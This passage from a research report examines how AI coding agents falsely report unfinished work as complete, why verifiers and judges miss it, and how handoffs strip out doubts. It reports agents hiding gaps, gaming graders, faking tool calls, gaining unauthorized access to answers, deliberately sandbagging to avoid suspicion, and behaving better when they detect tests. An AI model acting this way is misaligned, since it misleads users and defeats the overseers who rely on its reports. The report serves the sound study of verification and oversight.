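| Claude Sonnet 5 | 45 of 74 | 48 of 57 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 21 of 28 | 5 of 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 37 of 57 | 22 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 58 of 61 | 20 of 22 |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 70 of 75 | 64 of 64 |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 45 of 47 | 24 of 24 |
| All six | 276 of 342 | 183 of 195 |

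With subagents, 83% to 100% of each model's incomplete reviews did not disclose the gap. Misleading reports still fell by a third, from 276 to 183, because many more reviews were complete. Delegation therefore made users less likely to receive a misleading report, but made incomplete reviews harder to recognize. The share of incomplete reviews with misleading reports may have risen partly because the remaining gaps were probably smaller on average and so easier to overlook.

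These results concern the lead agent, or orchestrator. The researchers judged only its final message and saved report, not the subagents' reports. A subagent may have told the lead agent that it had read everything when it hadn't, or it may have disclosed a gap that the lead agent omitted from the summary. The lead agent may also not have assigned some of the files.

These possibilities matter for deciding which agent overclaimed. Evidence of a gap may have stayed in a subagent's context, in which case the lead agent passed on a false statement without any sign that it was false. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's acknowledgment that Opus 5 "can relay claims from subagents to users without verifying them".

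A lead agent can also check its subagents' findings without checking that they read every file. In one successful run, Claude Fable 5 used six subagents to read all 221 files of the payments service, then reported that it had rechecked every serious finding against the source code. Rechecking findings removes false alarms, but it doesn't reveal a file that no subagent opened. To find such a file, a lead agent would need to compare the list of files with the subagents' tool calls.

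### False reports in real coding sessions

The figure is lower in records of ordinary work, though it measures something different. Selena Zhang and her team at the research organization Transluce used a language-model judge to look for "overselling", in which an agent presents its work as more complete or better verified than the transcript supports. They counted only cases that were flagrant or had serious consequences, and found them in 1.8% of 4,788 sessions from SWE-chat, a public collection of conversations between developers and coding agents, and in 0.1% of 3,627 sessions from Transluce's own work.

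The difference between the two collections suggests that the rate depends heavily on the users and their tasks. Neither figure is directly comparable to OverclaimBench's 80.4%, which includes undisclosed omissions and covers only reviews that were already incomplete.

Dongmei Zhang (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, searched for SWE-chat sessions in which the agent had admitted to a false or unsupported report. Overstated success was the most common of four categories, ahead of misreported observations, misattributed evidence and faulty technical explanations. Dealing with a false report took an average of 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded response and execution time. These averages probably understate the time and effort lost to false reports in general, because the sample excludes sessions in which the falsehood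 never came to light.

A third study supports the view that false reports are a regular part of coding agents' failures. According to Smyth and colleagues, Tang and colleagues (2026) examined 20,574 coding sessions and found that inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes they identified. Like MAST's percentages, this figure is a share of recorded problems, not of sessions.

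### Training that rewards the look of success

Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which a grader scores the model's attempts at a task and training makes the behavior in high-scoring attempts more likely. If the grader sees only the final report, or a test that the agent can pass without doing the work, a convincing false report earns the same score as finished work. It also takes less work to produce, especially when the task is long. Smyth and colleagues cite OpenAI's statement that its o3 model made false claims about its actions because graders had rewarded attempts that looked successful.

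*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested whether training can make a model follow its grader in this way. The researchers took saved versions of o3 from early and late in a training run that included no safety training, made two copies of each, and trained the copies further on invented documents. One copy's documents described a grader that rewards finishing the task and an OpenAI leadership that prefers honesty, while the other copy's documents swapped the two preferences. The researchers then gave the copies a coding task in which they had to either keep a promise of honesty to a supervisor or break it to complete the task.

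| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise when the documents said the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The gap grew from 16 to 78 percentage points. The leadership's preference was always the opposite of the grader's, so the late version was following the grader's preference over that of the company that made it. This choice was often explicit in its written reasoning. The tendency to follow the grader also rose over the training run across 14 other coding tests, which used harmless preferences such as quotation mark style.

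The experiment shows that a belief about the grader can cause a model to choose completion over honesty. It doesn't show how often released models do so, since they also go through safety training. The invented documents may also have affected the absolute rates, because they drew attention to honesty in both conditions. The difference between the two copies is therefore more informative than either rate alone.

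Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, reports a related habit in coding models, which are often trained on real software projects and rewarded when the test suite passes. Gui gave such models unseen problems in an environment that could not leak the answers. Nearly every model still tried to find an existing answer, first in the project's history, then in the files that store that history, and then across the whole file system. The attempts were concentrated on the hardest problems. Gui concludes that the models learned this shortcut in training environments that did leak answers. That would explain why they kept searching where there was nothing to find, but Gui observed the models only after training.

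### Error, gaming or deception

The simplest explanation for a false completion report is that the model made a mistake, such as losing track of which files it had opened or describing the file it expected instead of the one it received. Smyth and colleagues saw something like the second mistake when they gave a model a proof with a faulty step. In some runs, the model restated the faulty step in its correct form and then approved the proof. It also stated that every step had a justification, although the faulty step had none. The model may have been reconstructing a familiar argument without checking the one in the file.

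Losing track is less convincing as a general explanation. If agents were miscounting, false claims of a complete review should be most common when only a few files remained. But runs that had read less than a tenth of the material made such claims about as often as runs that had read nearly all of it. An agent that opened one proof out of 240 is unlikely to have miscounted.

Smyth and colleagues suggest two other explanations, both of which trace the problem to training. The first is specification gaming, in which a model satisfies the measure of success without achieving the intended goal. Here, the model would have earned rewards in training for false reports that its graders couldn't detect. The second is goal misgeneralization, which could occur even if no false report was ever rewarded. The training tasks would have been easy enough that the model always did the work it reported, so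 it would have earned the same rewards whether its goal was to finish tasks or to report them finished. The difference would have appeared only later, when tasks became harder to finish.

The account of o3 and the promise experiment support the gaming explanation, at least for that model. So does a study that Smyth and colleagues cite, in which training on human ratings made models better at convincing evaluators without making them correspondingly more accurate. OverclaimBench's results can't distinguish between the two explanations, because both predict false reports on long and tedious tasks. A developer could check its training records to see whether false reports received high scores. If they did, the grader needs better evidence; otherwise, the training needs tasks in which a model can claim to have done work it hasn't done.

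Ryan Greenblatt's essay *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me*, published by Redwood Research, describes the pattern from a user's point of view. Greenblatt's impression is that models are improving faster at making their work seem good than at making it good, especially where the work is hard to check. He sees the problems mostly on larger or more difficult tasks and on those that a program can't easily check. Both training explanations predict this, but ordinary error could produce the same pattern, since people and models make more mistakes on hard tasks.

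A false report is deliberate deception only if the model represents the report as false and produces it in order to mislead. The agent that deleted the test had mentioned the deletion in its reasoning moments before it reported the tests as converted, so it had the information. But its reasoning contained no plan to mislead the user. AI Digest's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes a similar pattern in the AI Village, a long-running project in which agents work together, each with its own computer. After watching 16 models for dozens to hundreds of hours each, the project's staff had seen many self-serving falsehoods, but they had not seen an agent state in its reasoning that it would lie and then do it.

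A model can act on a belief without writing it down, so the absence of a stated intention is weak evidence that it had none. There is also direct evidence that models hide what they did from graders. Højmark and colleagues cite a case from Anthropic in which a Claude Mythos model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The evaluator METR investigated a 2026 incident in which OpenAI agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a test. Smyth and colleagues report that METR found clear evidence of faked tool calls in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts.

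Those cases came from tests where the agents were trying to get around the scoring, so they don't establish that routine completion reports are deceptive. Anthropic wrote in a September 2026 safety report that its monitoring had found no long-term strategic deception. A learned habit of presenting work as finished can explain most false completion reports without assuming that the agent planned to deceive.

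The cause of a false report affects how a pipeline can catch it. An agent that is mistaken, or that has only learned to write confident reports, leaves an accurate trajectory that a verifier can compare with the report. If the agent fakes tool calls, the trajectory is false too, so the verifier would need a record that the agent can't change.

### Do stronger models report more honestly?

Smyth and colleagues found no sign that more capable models within the Claude or GPT family were more honest about incomplete reviews. With only three models in each family, the test could easily have missed a modest effect. The models' ranking also changed between experiments. In the main test, Opus 5 gave misleading reports on 59.0% of its incomplete reviews, the lowest share among the Claude models, and Sonnet 5 did so on 82.7%, the highest. When the researchers prohibited subagents, Opus 5 had the highest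 share, 75.0%, and Sonnet 5 the lowest, 60.8%.

Stronger models can mislead users less often by finishing more of the work. GPT-5.6-sol found the most planted defects of the three GPT-5.6 models. It hid the missing work in nearly all of its incomplete reviews, but fewer of its reviews were incomplete. It produced misleading reports in 56 of 100 runs, compared with 75 for GPT-5.6-luna. That improvement may not last if users respond by assigning longer tasks.

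Training aimed at the problem hasn't removed it either. After o3, OpenAI rewarded models for admitting that they couldn't complete impossible tasks, but on OverclaimBench the later GPT-5.6 models still misled in 93.6% of their incomplete reviews. The benchmark's tasks were all possible, so the models may not have generalized from admitting that a task is impossible to admitting that they haven't finished a possible one.

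Results for newer models are mixed. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a LessWrong post, describes a few days of tentative tests of Claude Fable 5.2 on tasks with a planted opportunity to cheat. Fable 5.2 cheated in about 10% of runs, against about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. But in some runs it reported using different numbers from those in its code, which made its solutions look legitimate. Overall, peralice judged that it lied and overclaimed about as much as Opus 5.5. Anthropic found Claude Mythos 5.1 less honest under pressure than other recent Claude models, because it more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false.

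Newer models are also better at recognizing tests, which makes any improvement harder to interpret. When peralice added a line saying that a task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2's rate of cheating on it fell from 34% to 7%, while Fable 5.1's barely changed. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points to a similar trend in Anthropic's own audits. In 43% of the audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity indicated that awareness of being tested had shaped a choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. Anthropic said little about how that awareness changed the model's behavior. A pipeline's developer therefore can't assume that a model that makes fewer false reports in an audit will improve as much in ordinary work.

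## How verifiers approve work they have not checked

A pipeline that can't count on honest reports depends on its verifier to find unfinished work. In the invented migration, the verifier read "Migration complete" and approved it, and it would have done the same if the subagent had copied two tables or none. An approval carries no information if the verifier would also have approved bad work. Verifiers that do far more than read one sentence can still have this weakness.

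### Checks that can't find the fault

A status field can make it look as though an agent checked its work when it did not. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) reports an example from AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated email, payment, shopping and music apps (not the agent team of the same name). An AppWorld agent can write "success" or "fail" to a database when it stops. Agents built to two of the four designs wrote "success" in all 2,602 runs in which they wrote a status, whether or not they had done the task. An orchestrator therefore cannot use the field to tell whether these agents succeeded.

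More often, the verifier does run a check, but only an easy one. Cemri and colleagues describe a chess program that ChatDev, the simulated software company, both wrote and reviewed. The program compiled and passed review, but it had bugs that appeared only when it ran, and no agent had tested it against the rules of chess. Compiling shows only that the code is valid in its programming language. To find out whether the program rejects illegal moves, a reviewer would have to run it and try one, such as moving a bishop like a rook.

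Many of the verifiers in the study checked only for compilation errors or leftover "TODO" comments, although they had been told to verify thoroughly. Adding a step that checked the program against the overall purpose of the task improved ChatDev's success rate by 15.6% with the same underlying model. The model could evidently do a better check than the original review phases required.

A verifier that reads a subagent's report instead of inspecting the end state can judge only what the subagent wrote. Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, tested a similar verifier on simulated customer-service tasks. It received at most the last eight messages, each cut to 300 characters, and had no access to the database. Such a verifier can reject an agent that admits failure, but it has little evidence to dispute a claim of success.

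Some verifiers do a lot of work but add nothing, because they repeat the subagent's reasoning from the same inputs. A verifier that rereads twelve "accepted" messages from a copy queue will conclude, as the subagent did, that twelve tables reached the new server, even though the messages only show that the queue accepted the requests. Krishnamaneni (2026) points out in *Selective Verification in Multi-Agent Orchestration with Large Language Models* that agents can agree because they relied on the same flawed evidence.

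A verifier can also check carefully but against the wrong requirements. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026) lists cases in which judges accepted failed phone tasks because they overlooked part of the request or a condition such as "nearest" or "cheapest". Rosset, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents*, found that this can happen when a model writes its grading criteria and applies them in a single step, because it tends to fit the criteria to what the agent did. Models also invent requirements, which leads them to reject good work.

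A verifier can find a fault and still approve the work. An engineering post from Anthropic describes an evaluator agent that tested applications written by another agent. In early runs it identified real problems, then concluded that they weren't serious after all and approved the work. Its tool calls were real and the evidence was already in its context, so more evidence would not have helped. It also tested superficially and missed subtler bugs. The post's author spent several rounds reading the evaluator's logs and revising its prompt before the grades seemed reasonable, and it still missed some bugs in deeply nested features.

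### How often judges miss a false success

Advani tested whether language-model judges can recognize false success, using runs in which a program had already checked the end state against the task. Most of the data came from tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations. Of 9,876 runs by agents from eight model families, 1,730 failed. Advani sorted the failed runs by the wording of the agent's last message, counting phrases such as "has been processed" as claims of success and phrases such as "I'm unable" as admissions of failure. Messages with both or neither were classed as ambiguous.

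AppWorld didn't need this sorting because the agents had written their own verdicts to the database. Advani used only the two agent designs that sometimes wrote "fail", which left 1,879 failed runs with a stated verdict.

| Tasks | Failed runs | False success | Admitted failure | Ambiguous |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench, airline | 393 | 45% | 38% | 17% |
| tau2-bench, retail | 895 | 47% | 28% | 24% |
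| tau2-bench, telecom | 442 | 3% | 79% | 18% |
| AppWorld, self-assessing agents | 1,879 | 75.8% | 24.2% | – |

These figures are shares of failures. About 6% of all tau2-bench runs were false successes. The AppWorld figure comes from much older models, such as GPT-4o and Llama 3, and leaves out runs that ended without a verdict.

The low figure for telecom is the most interesting for pipeline design. In telecom tasks, the simulated customer also has tools and can check the state of the service, so when an agent announces a repair, the customer may reply that the phone still doesn't work. In the airline and retail tasks, only the agent can change the database. Advani suggests this difference explains the low figure, but only as a hypothesis, because telecom is the only domain in the data where the customer has tools, it had just 15 false successes, and its tasks also differ from those in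 the other domains.

Advani compared judges by AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the probability that a judge gives a randomly chosen false success a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counting as half. A perfect judge would score 1 and a coin toss 0.5. A judge that scores below 0.5 ranks more pairs wrongly than correctly.

Five models judged conversations from tau2-bench: GPT-4o, o3-mini, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Llama 3.3-70B and DeepSeek-R1. Each read about 300 conversations under five sets of instructions. One set left out the agent's final message, and another supplied a checklist. Three of the judges also received the full task specification, including the actions the agent should have taken. Claude Sonnet 4.5 got the highest score of any combination, 0.640, without the final message. It scored 0.632 with the specification.

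Advani also trained simple classifiers on labeled runs to learn which words, or which requests to the apps' software, tend to accompany false success. The classifiers did much better than the judges on tasks that were not in their training data.

| Comparison | Best judge's AUROC | Classifier's AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| tau2-bench: false successes against real successes | 0.64 | 0.83 |
| AppWorld: false successes against admitted failures | 0.54 | 0.95 |

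The AppWorld comparison is unfair to the judges, and their score of 0.54 doesn't show that they failed. Advani asked them whether the agent had completed its task, and the right answer was no in both groups. A judge that always answered correctly would have had no reason to rank one group above the other, so it would also have scored about 0.5. The classifier, however, had learned to tell the two groups apart. On tau2-bench, the judges' question did distinguish the groups, and the judges did badly.

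Another of Advani's comparisons exaggerates the gap between the classifier and the best judge, because the two were tested on different mixes of runs. If each flags 10% of runs for human review, the classifier is reported to catch 72% of the false successes and the judge 13%. Half of the classifier's flags were correct, so false successes made up about 7% of its runs (10% × 50% / 72%). The same calculation for the judge, with 58% of its flags correct, gives about 45%. At that rate, flagging 10% of runs can catch at most 22% of the false successes. AUROC doesn't depend on the mix, so the scores of 0.83 for the classifier and 0.64 for the judge are the better measure of the difference.

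### Why confident wording misled the judges

The clearest evidence comes from judges' scores for failed tau2-bench runs. When one agent falsely claimed success and another admitted failure, Advani's judges rated the admitted failure as the more likely failure in most pairs, with AUROCs between 0.18 and 0.30. A good judge would mark both as equally unfinished. On a scale from 0 to 1, three judges gave confidently worded runs failure scores 0.27 to 0.36 lower than those of runs with an admission.

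In a small experiment, GPT-4o rewrote the final messages of runs in which the agent had admitted failure, replacing the admissions with confident claims of success and leaving the tool calls unchanged. GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, acting as judges, each changed their verdict on 11 of 45 runs.

An agent's confident wording probably indicates success most of the time. More than 80% of the tau2-bench runs succeeded, and an agent that has finished a refund will normally say so. A judge that relies on the closing message will agree with the database in most conversations, but its errors will be concentrated on the false successes, the runs a verifier is meant to catch.

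The wording can't be the whole explanation. When Advani removed the final message, Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved only from 0.576 to 0.640, and DeepSeek-R1 got slightly worse. The task specification didn't help either, so Advani concludes that the judges had the information they needed and failed to use it. The judges may also have lacked some evidence. The transcripts prepared for the classifiers cut each tool result to 300 characters, and if the judges read the same transcripts, they may not have seen the details that mattered.

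A later experiment with newer judges points the other way. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents*, Li (2026) asked GPT-6 Sol, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5 mini to judge patches (code changes) that 21 agents had written to fix 100 real software bugs, and randomly varied whether the judges also saw the agent's final message. Seeing the message did not make any of the three judges detectably more likely to accept a failed patch. This may be because they could see the code either way, while a customer-service judge has less evidence besides the conversation. The newer models may also be harder to persuade. The two studies differ in both respects, so comparing them can't show which matters more.

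Advani's tau2-bench labels came from text patterns in the final message, and the main classifier took that same message as input, so it may have learned to reproduce the labels from those patterns. Three checks make this less likely to explain the whole result. A person agreed with 91.5% of 200 sampled labels, removing the 30 most informative terms hardly changed the score, and a classifier without access to the final message did almost as well.

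The more serious problem is that the classifier transfers poorly to new work. When trained on airline tasks and tested on retail ones, or the reverse, it scored only 0.66 to 0.70, and it needed 50 to 100 labeled examples of each type from the new domain to recover most of the loss. It also does not inspect the database. In the rewriting experiment, it flagged only 10 of the 50 altered runs, even though they met the study's own definition of false success. Advani recommends using such classifiers to choose which runs a person should review, since half of the runs flagged at the 10% setting were false alarms.

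### What a verifier has to see

Verifiers, like orchestrators, often receive a subagent's work in condensed form. Sheshanarayana and Goli (2026), in *Do Verifier Judgments Survive Abstraction?*, measured how this affects verdicts. They asked seven language models to judge recorded runs from four benchmarks with known correct verdicts. They kept the cases that each model judged correctly, then showed that model the same runs with part of the evidence hidden.

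| What the verifier could no longer see | Correct verdicts lost |
|---|---|
| The separate operations inside a combined action | 31.0% |
| What a subagent did between receiving its assignment and returning its result | 30.9% |
| The details of the earlier history | 20.3% |

A lost verdict was either wrong or missing, and the balance between the two depended on the verifier's instructions. When the researchers hid the operations inside combined actions, verifiers that answered directly gave a wrong verdict in 15.8% of cases and no verdict in 0.7%. Verifiers that first had to identify their evidence and decide whether it was sufficient gave fewer wrong verdicts (10.6%) but more often gave none (24.0%). Requiring these steps is better if the harness holds back work without a verdict, but worse if it lets that work through.

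Restoring the hidden record recovered 85.5% of the lost verdicts. In a follow-up with two of the models on two benchmarks, asking again with the same condensed evidence recovered 23% to 33%. Adding only the names of the actions and tools recovered 34% to 54%, and adding the exact record recovered 74% to 83%. For the migration, this suggests that a list of twelve copy commands is much less useful to a verifier than the same list with each command's output.

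Asking again recovered some of the lost verdicts, which also shows that some were unstable to begin with. Many of the models were only moderately accurate even with the full record, so some of their correct verdicts must have been lucky. The benchmarks also included questions about safety and about which of two runs was better. The 31% loss therefore does not estimate how often a verifier overlooks unfinished work. The comparison between asking again and restoring the record is more informative because it holds the model and the run constant.

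Advani's judges suggest that having the record isn't enough if the verifier handles it badly. Rosset and colleagues built a verifier for agents that operate websites. It writes its criteria from the task alone, before it sees the run. It then scores every screenshot for relevance to each criterion, examines the most relevant ones closely, and gives them precedence over the agent's claims. An older verifier from the WebVoyager benchmark instead puts the screenshots and the agent's final answer into a single prompt.

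| Verifier | Failed runs approved, 140 in-house runs | Good runs rejected, 140 in-house runs | Failed runs approved, 106 outside runs | Good runs rejected, 106 outside runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager with GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
| WebVoyager with GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| Rosset and colleagues' verifier with GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The researchers refined their verifier on the 140 in-house runs, so the 106 runs labeled by outside annotators are the fairer test. The older verifier did better on both sets with a stronger model, but it also rejected a larger share of good runs. The new design approved far fewer failed runs than the old one did with the same model, but it rejected almost a third of the good runs.

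The outside human annotators also missed things. When they saw the new verifier's reasoning, they changed 16.6% of their verdicts on whether the task had succeeded, nearly always from success to failure after the verifier had identified something they had overlooked.

Some of the improvement may come from setting the standard before looking at the work. *Let's Think in Two Steps* (2025) reports that models from more than 13 families tend to approve agents' behavior too readily. Having the model first describe good behavior raised its detection of failures by 25 percentage points. Similarly, the evaluator in Anthropic's post agreed with the coding agent on what "done" would mean before each stage of the work, with 27 criteria for one stage. It then clicked through the running application as a user would.

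Some facts never appear in the trajectory. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* describes completed tasks that judges rejected because the change, such as an item deleted from a database, did not show on the screen. The remedy is to let the verifier query the end state. In the migration, a verifier would need the company's original request and the result of a fresh query to the new server.

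### What an approval is worth

How much an orchestrator should trust an approval depends on three rates. Let p be the share of work that is bad before the check. Let m, the miss rate, be the share of bad work that the verifier approves, and let f, the false-rejection rate, be the share of good work that it rejects. Bad work that gets through makes up pm of the total, and good work that gets through makes up (1 − p)(1 − f). The share of approved work that is bad is therefore:

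P(bad given approved) = pm / (pm + (1 − p)(1 − f))

Suppose a subagent submits 100 migrations, 20 of them bad, and the verifier wrongly rejects 5% of the good ones, so it approves 76 of the 80. If it misses 70% of the bad ones, it also approves 14 of those, and about 16% of the approved migrations (14 of 90) are bad. If it misses only 10%, it approves 2 bad ones, and the share falls to about 3% (2 of 78).

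A verifier that approves everything leaves the share at 20%, but every migration now has an approval. This can be worse than having no verifier, because the approval gives the orchestrator a reason to skip counting the tables, which it might otherwise have done before ordering the deletion of the old ones.

The formula is easier to use with odds. The odds that approved work is bad are the odds before verification multiplied by m / (1 − f), the rate at which the verifier approves bad work divided by the rate at which it approves good work. If the two rates are equal, approval doesn't change the odds, however long the verifier spent on the work. With a miss rate of 70% and a false-rejection rate of 5%, the multiplier is 0.74, so approval lowers the odds by only about a quarter.

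This failure is hard to see in overall accuracy. The verifier that misses 70% of bad migrations judges 82 of the 100 correctly, and one that approves everything judges 80 correctly. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend measuring how often a verifier accepts the worker's actual errors.

Several of the studies above measured both error rates, so the formula can show how reliable their verifiers' approvals would be if 20% of the work were bad. Li's figures are medians over 35 coding agents and 250 bugs. The web figures come from the 106 runs with outside annotators.

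| Verifier | Miss rate | False-rejection rate | Share of approved work that is bad, if p = 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves everything | 100% | 0% | 20% |
| GPT-5 mini reading code patches | 66% | 13% | 16% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash reading code patches | 66% | 10% | 15% |
| GPT-6 Sol reading code patches | 40% | 22% | 11% |
| WebVoyager's verifier with GPT-4o | 60% | 12% | 15% |
| Rosset and colleagues' verifier | 8% | 31% | 3% |

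Li measured miss rates close to 70% for two recent judges, which read the bug report and the patch but could not run the code. Li counted a patch as failed if it didn't pass the project's tests. Such tests sometimes reject a correct fix, so the true miss rates may be somewhat lower.

An approval is also less reliable when the agent fails more often, as Zhang and colleagues' customer-service verifier shows. In retail tasks, it rejected 83 of 137 bad runs and 16 of 92 good ones. In six of the other 54 bad runs, the agent never claimed completion, so the verifier did not review them, leaving 48 wrong approvals. Bad runs made up 60% of all retail runs and 42% of those the verifier did not reject. In airline tasks, where 71% of runs were bad, it rejected 25 of 41 bad runs and 7 of 17 good ones. Of the 26 runs it did not reject, 16 (62%) were bad. The airline sample is small, but the arithmetic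 behind this pattern holds in general.

This verifier saw only the end of each conversation but still caught about 61% of the bad runs in both domains, which may seem surprising after Advani's results. Many of those runs were probably easy to reject because the agent had admitted failure or transferred the customer to a person. The miss rate for false successes, the runs for which an orchestrator most needs the verifier, could be much higher than these totals suggest.

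Making the subagent more reliable can help as much as improving the verifier. If only 5% of migrations were bad, about 4% of approved migrations would be bad even with a verifier that missed 70% of the bad ones and rejected 5% of the good ones. If the share of bad migrations stays at 20%, reducing the share among approved migrations to 1% requires a verifier that misses no more than about 4% of the bad ones.

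A verifier can also reach a miss rate of zero by rejecting everything. *VerifierBench* (2026), which tests programs that models write to check agents' work, found that 68 to 75 of the 222 programs in one batch rejected every case. These programs produced more than 93% of the batch's false rejections. A high average false-rejection rate may therefore come from a minority of useless verifiers rather than from verifiers being too strict in general. A developer can find the useless ones by giving each verifier a piece of work known to be good.

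Neither error rate is fixed for a given verifier. On the same bugs, Li's judges accepted failed patches from the more capable half of the agents 21 to 26 percentage points more often than those from the less capable half. Eight other agent configurations showed the same pattern. Stronger agents fail less often, but their failures are harder to tell from successes. When a developer upgrades a subagent, p is likely to fall and m to rise, so a miss rate measured on the old subagent's errors may make approvals of the new subagent's work look more trustworthy than they are.

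## How a false success travels to the orchestrator and beyond

In the hypothetical migration, the orchestrator's context now contains "Migration complete" and the verifier's approval. The orchestrator will use both in plans, assignments and reports, and the agents that read those will have even less information about the database than the orchestrator has.

A false success can also start during a handoff, even when no agent has made a false report. Suppose the subagent had written, "Nine tables copied and counted. The queue accepted the last three, but I haven't confirmed that they arrived." The orchestrator shortens this in its notes to "Migration complete, final confirmation pending", then writes a plan from those notes that begins, "With the migration complete, delete the old tables". Each version is a plausible shortening of the one before, but the last is false and gives no one a reason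 to count the tables.

### How doubts drop out of a handoff

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this process "confidence laundering" in *Confidence Laundering in Agent Systems*. An agent makes an uncertain decision, the handoff leaves out the uncertainty, and later agents trust the result more than they should. Ordinary message formats encourage this because they make an agent send a single option even when it has weighed several.

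In one example, an agent chooses among three search queries. It sends the same query whether it gave the three probabilities of 0.95, 0.03 and 0.02 or of 0.36, 0.34 and 0.30, so the receiver can't tell a firm choice from a near tie. Similarly, "Migration complete" reads the same whether the subagent counted twelve tables or assumed they were all there.

Shi and colleagues had a small model, Qwen-1.5B, answer questions by web search 20 times each, and measured its uncertainty by the spread of its answers. The model's internal activity predicted this uncertainty better than the answer alone, the answer with a confidence score, or the answer with a verbal description of the doubt. The researchers therefore propose that agents pass on such internal signals, but users of commercial models usually cannot access them. A separate comparison across several models is more encouraging for ordinary pipelines,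 since every model became less overconfident when it received some signal of uncertainty.

A doubt can lose its effect even when it stays in the text. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, tested this with simulated office tasks that an agent must not complete until an obstacle, such as a missing approval, is resolved. In each of 1,296 runs, a reviewer that could see all the rules correctly identified the obstacle. A model then wrote a handoff, and an executor that couldn't see the full rules used it to choose an action. In one example, the reviewer noted that a document for a vendor lacked security approval. The model that wrote the handoff called the approval a formality, and the executor acknowledged that the approval was missing but asked to send the document anyway.

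| Type of handoff | Handoffs in which the obstacle lost its force | Runs in which the executor chose a forbidden action |
|---|---|---|
| Reviewer's finding passed on directly | 0% | 0% |
| Summary that keeps the required fields | 27.8% | 0% |
| Existing plan placed ahead of the obstacle | 65.3% | 29.2% |
| Repeated statements that the risk is low | 76.4% | 33.3% |
| Approval left for the next agent to sort out | 76.7% | 60.8% |
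| Several rounds of summarizing | 97.2% | 31.9% |

Repeated summarizing damaged almost every handoff, but it led to about half as many forbidden actions as leaving the approval to the next agent. A developer who checks only the final action would therefore miss most of the damage.

Sun and colleagues then ran 64 handoffs, most of them damaged, twice each. Without repairs, the executor chose a forbidden action in 85.2% of runs. The rate fell to zero when the researchers restored four pieces of information: the instruction to stop, the missing condition, who could resolve it, and what the executor could do meanwhile. Telling the executor to check its authorization lowered the rate to 1.6%, but left the handoff damaged for the next reader.

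In a related test with freshly written handoffs, adding only the missing condition reduced forbidden actions from 81.2% to 73.4%, while adding only the instruction to stop reduced them to zero. In the migration, a note that three tables are unconfirmed may therefore do little. An instruction such as "Do not delete the old tables until the new server has twelve" makes clear how the next agent should act on that doubt.

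These percentages don't estimate how often ordinary pipelines lose a warning, because the researchers designed the handoffs to put pressure on the obstacle. They also told the executor to treat the handoff as authoritative and not to stop for mere caveats. The models differed widely. GPT-5.4-mini never chose a forbidden action in its 216 runs, while DeepSeek's V4-Pro did so in 58.3% of its runs with extended reasoning.

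### Summaries written from summaries

Long jobs often involve a chain of summaries, each written from the one before. Yibo Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, measured how much this hurts performance in 56 small text games with hidden rules. An agent that knew nothing about a game usually failed, but one that received the rules in a 300-character note nearly always did well. The main comparison was between one agent that played a game eight times and remembered everything, and eight agents that each played once and left a 300-character note for the next.

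All six models learned less in the chain. Between 19% and 48% of what an agent gained from its own history did not carry over through the notes, and for most models the eighth agent did about as well as a single agent on its fourth game. Liu then varied what the writer and the next player could see. The scores below, out of 5, are for GPT-6.1 Sol on the ten games where its loss was largest.

| Source of the player's knowledge | Mean score in games 5–8 |
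|---|---|
| 300-character note, written from the previous note and one game | 1.65 |
| 300-character note, written from the full record of all earlier games | 3.47 |
| Full record of all earlier games | 4.29 |
| Player's own memory of all earlier games | 4.24 |

A new agent with the full record did as well as one that had played all the games, so changing agents did not lower the score. Shortening the record to one note did lower it, and writing each note from the previous note lowered it by more than twice as much. Selecting the ten worst games probably exaggerates the second loss, since some will have scored low by chance. Across all 56 games, writing each note from the full record raised the score from 3.77 to 4.16, recovering about 60% of the loss.

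Instructions to the writer made little difference, even when they asked for a list of what was confirmed, ruled out and still open. Longer notes helped, probably because they had room for raw observations as well as conclusions. The design Jarmak recommends fits these results. The system keeps an unaltered record and rebuilds summaries from it, because overwriting a summary can't restore what it left out.

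The notes mostly failed by leaving rules out. In later notes by the two strongest models, only 4–6% of the facts were wrong. But wrong statements tended to persist. In GPT-6.1 Sol's chains, the next note repeated a wrong statement 60% of the time and corrected it 16% of the time. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 49% and 20%. These writers had just played the game and had a chance to discover the error, unlike an orchestrator that reads only reports.

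Players had to work out the rules themselves, and such rules are harder to hand over than a count of tables. The results apply more directly to knowledge that builds up over several attempts. For example, if the migration's copy queue silently drops very large tables, one subagent might see only a single odd result. Only an agent that could compare records from several runs would see the pattern.

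### When a claim becomes a premise

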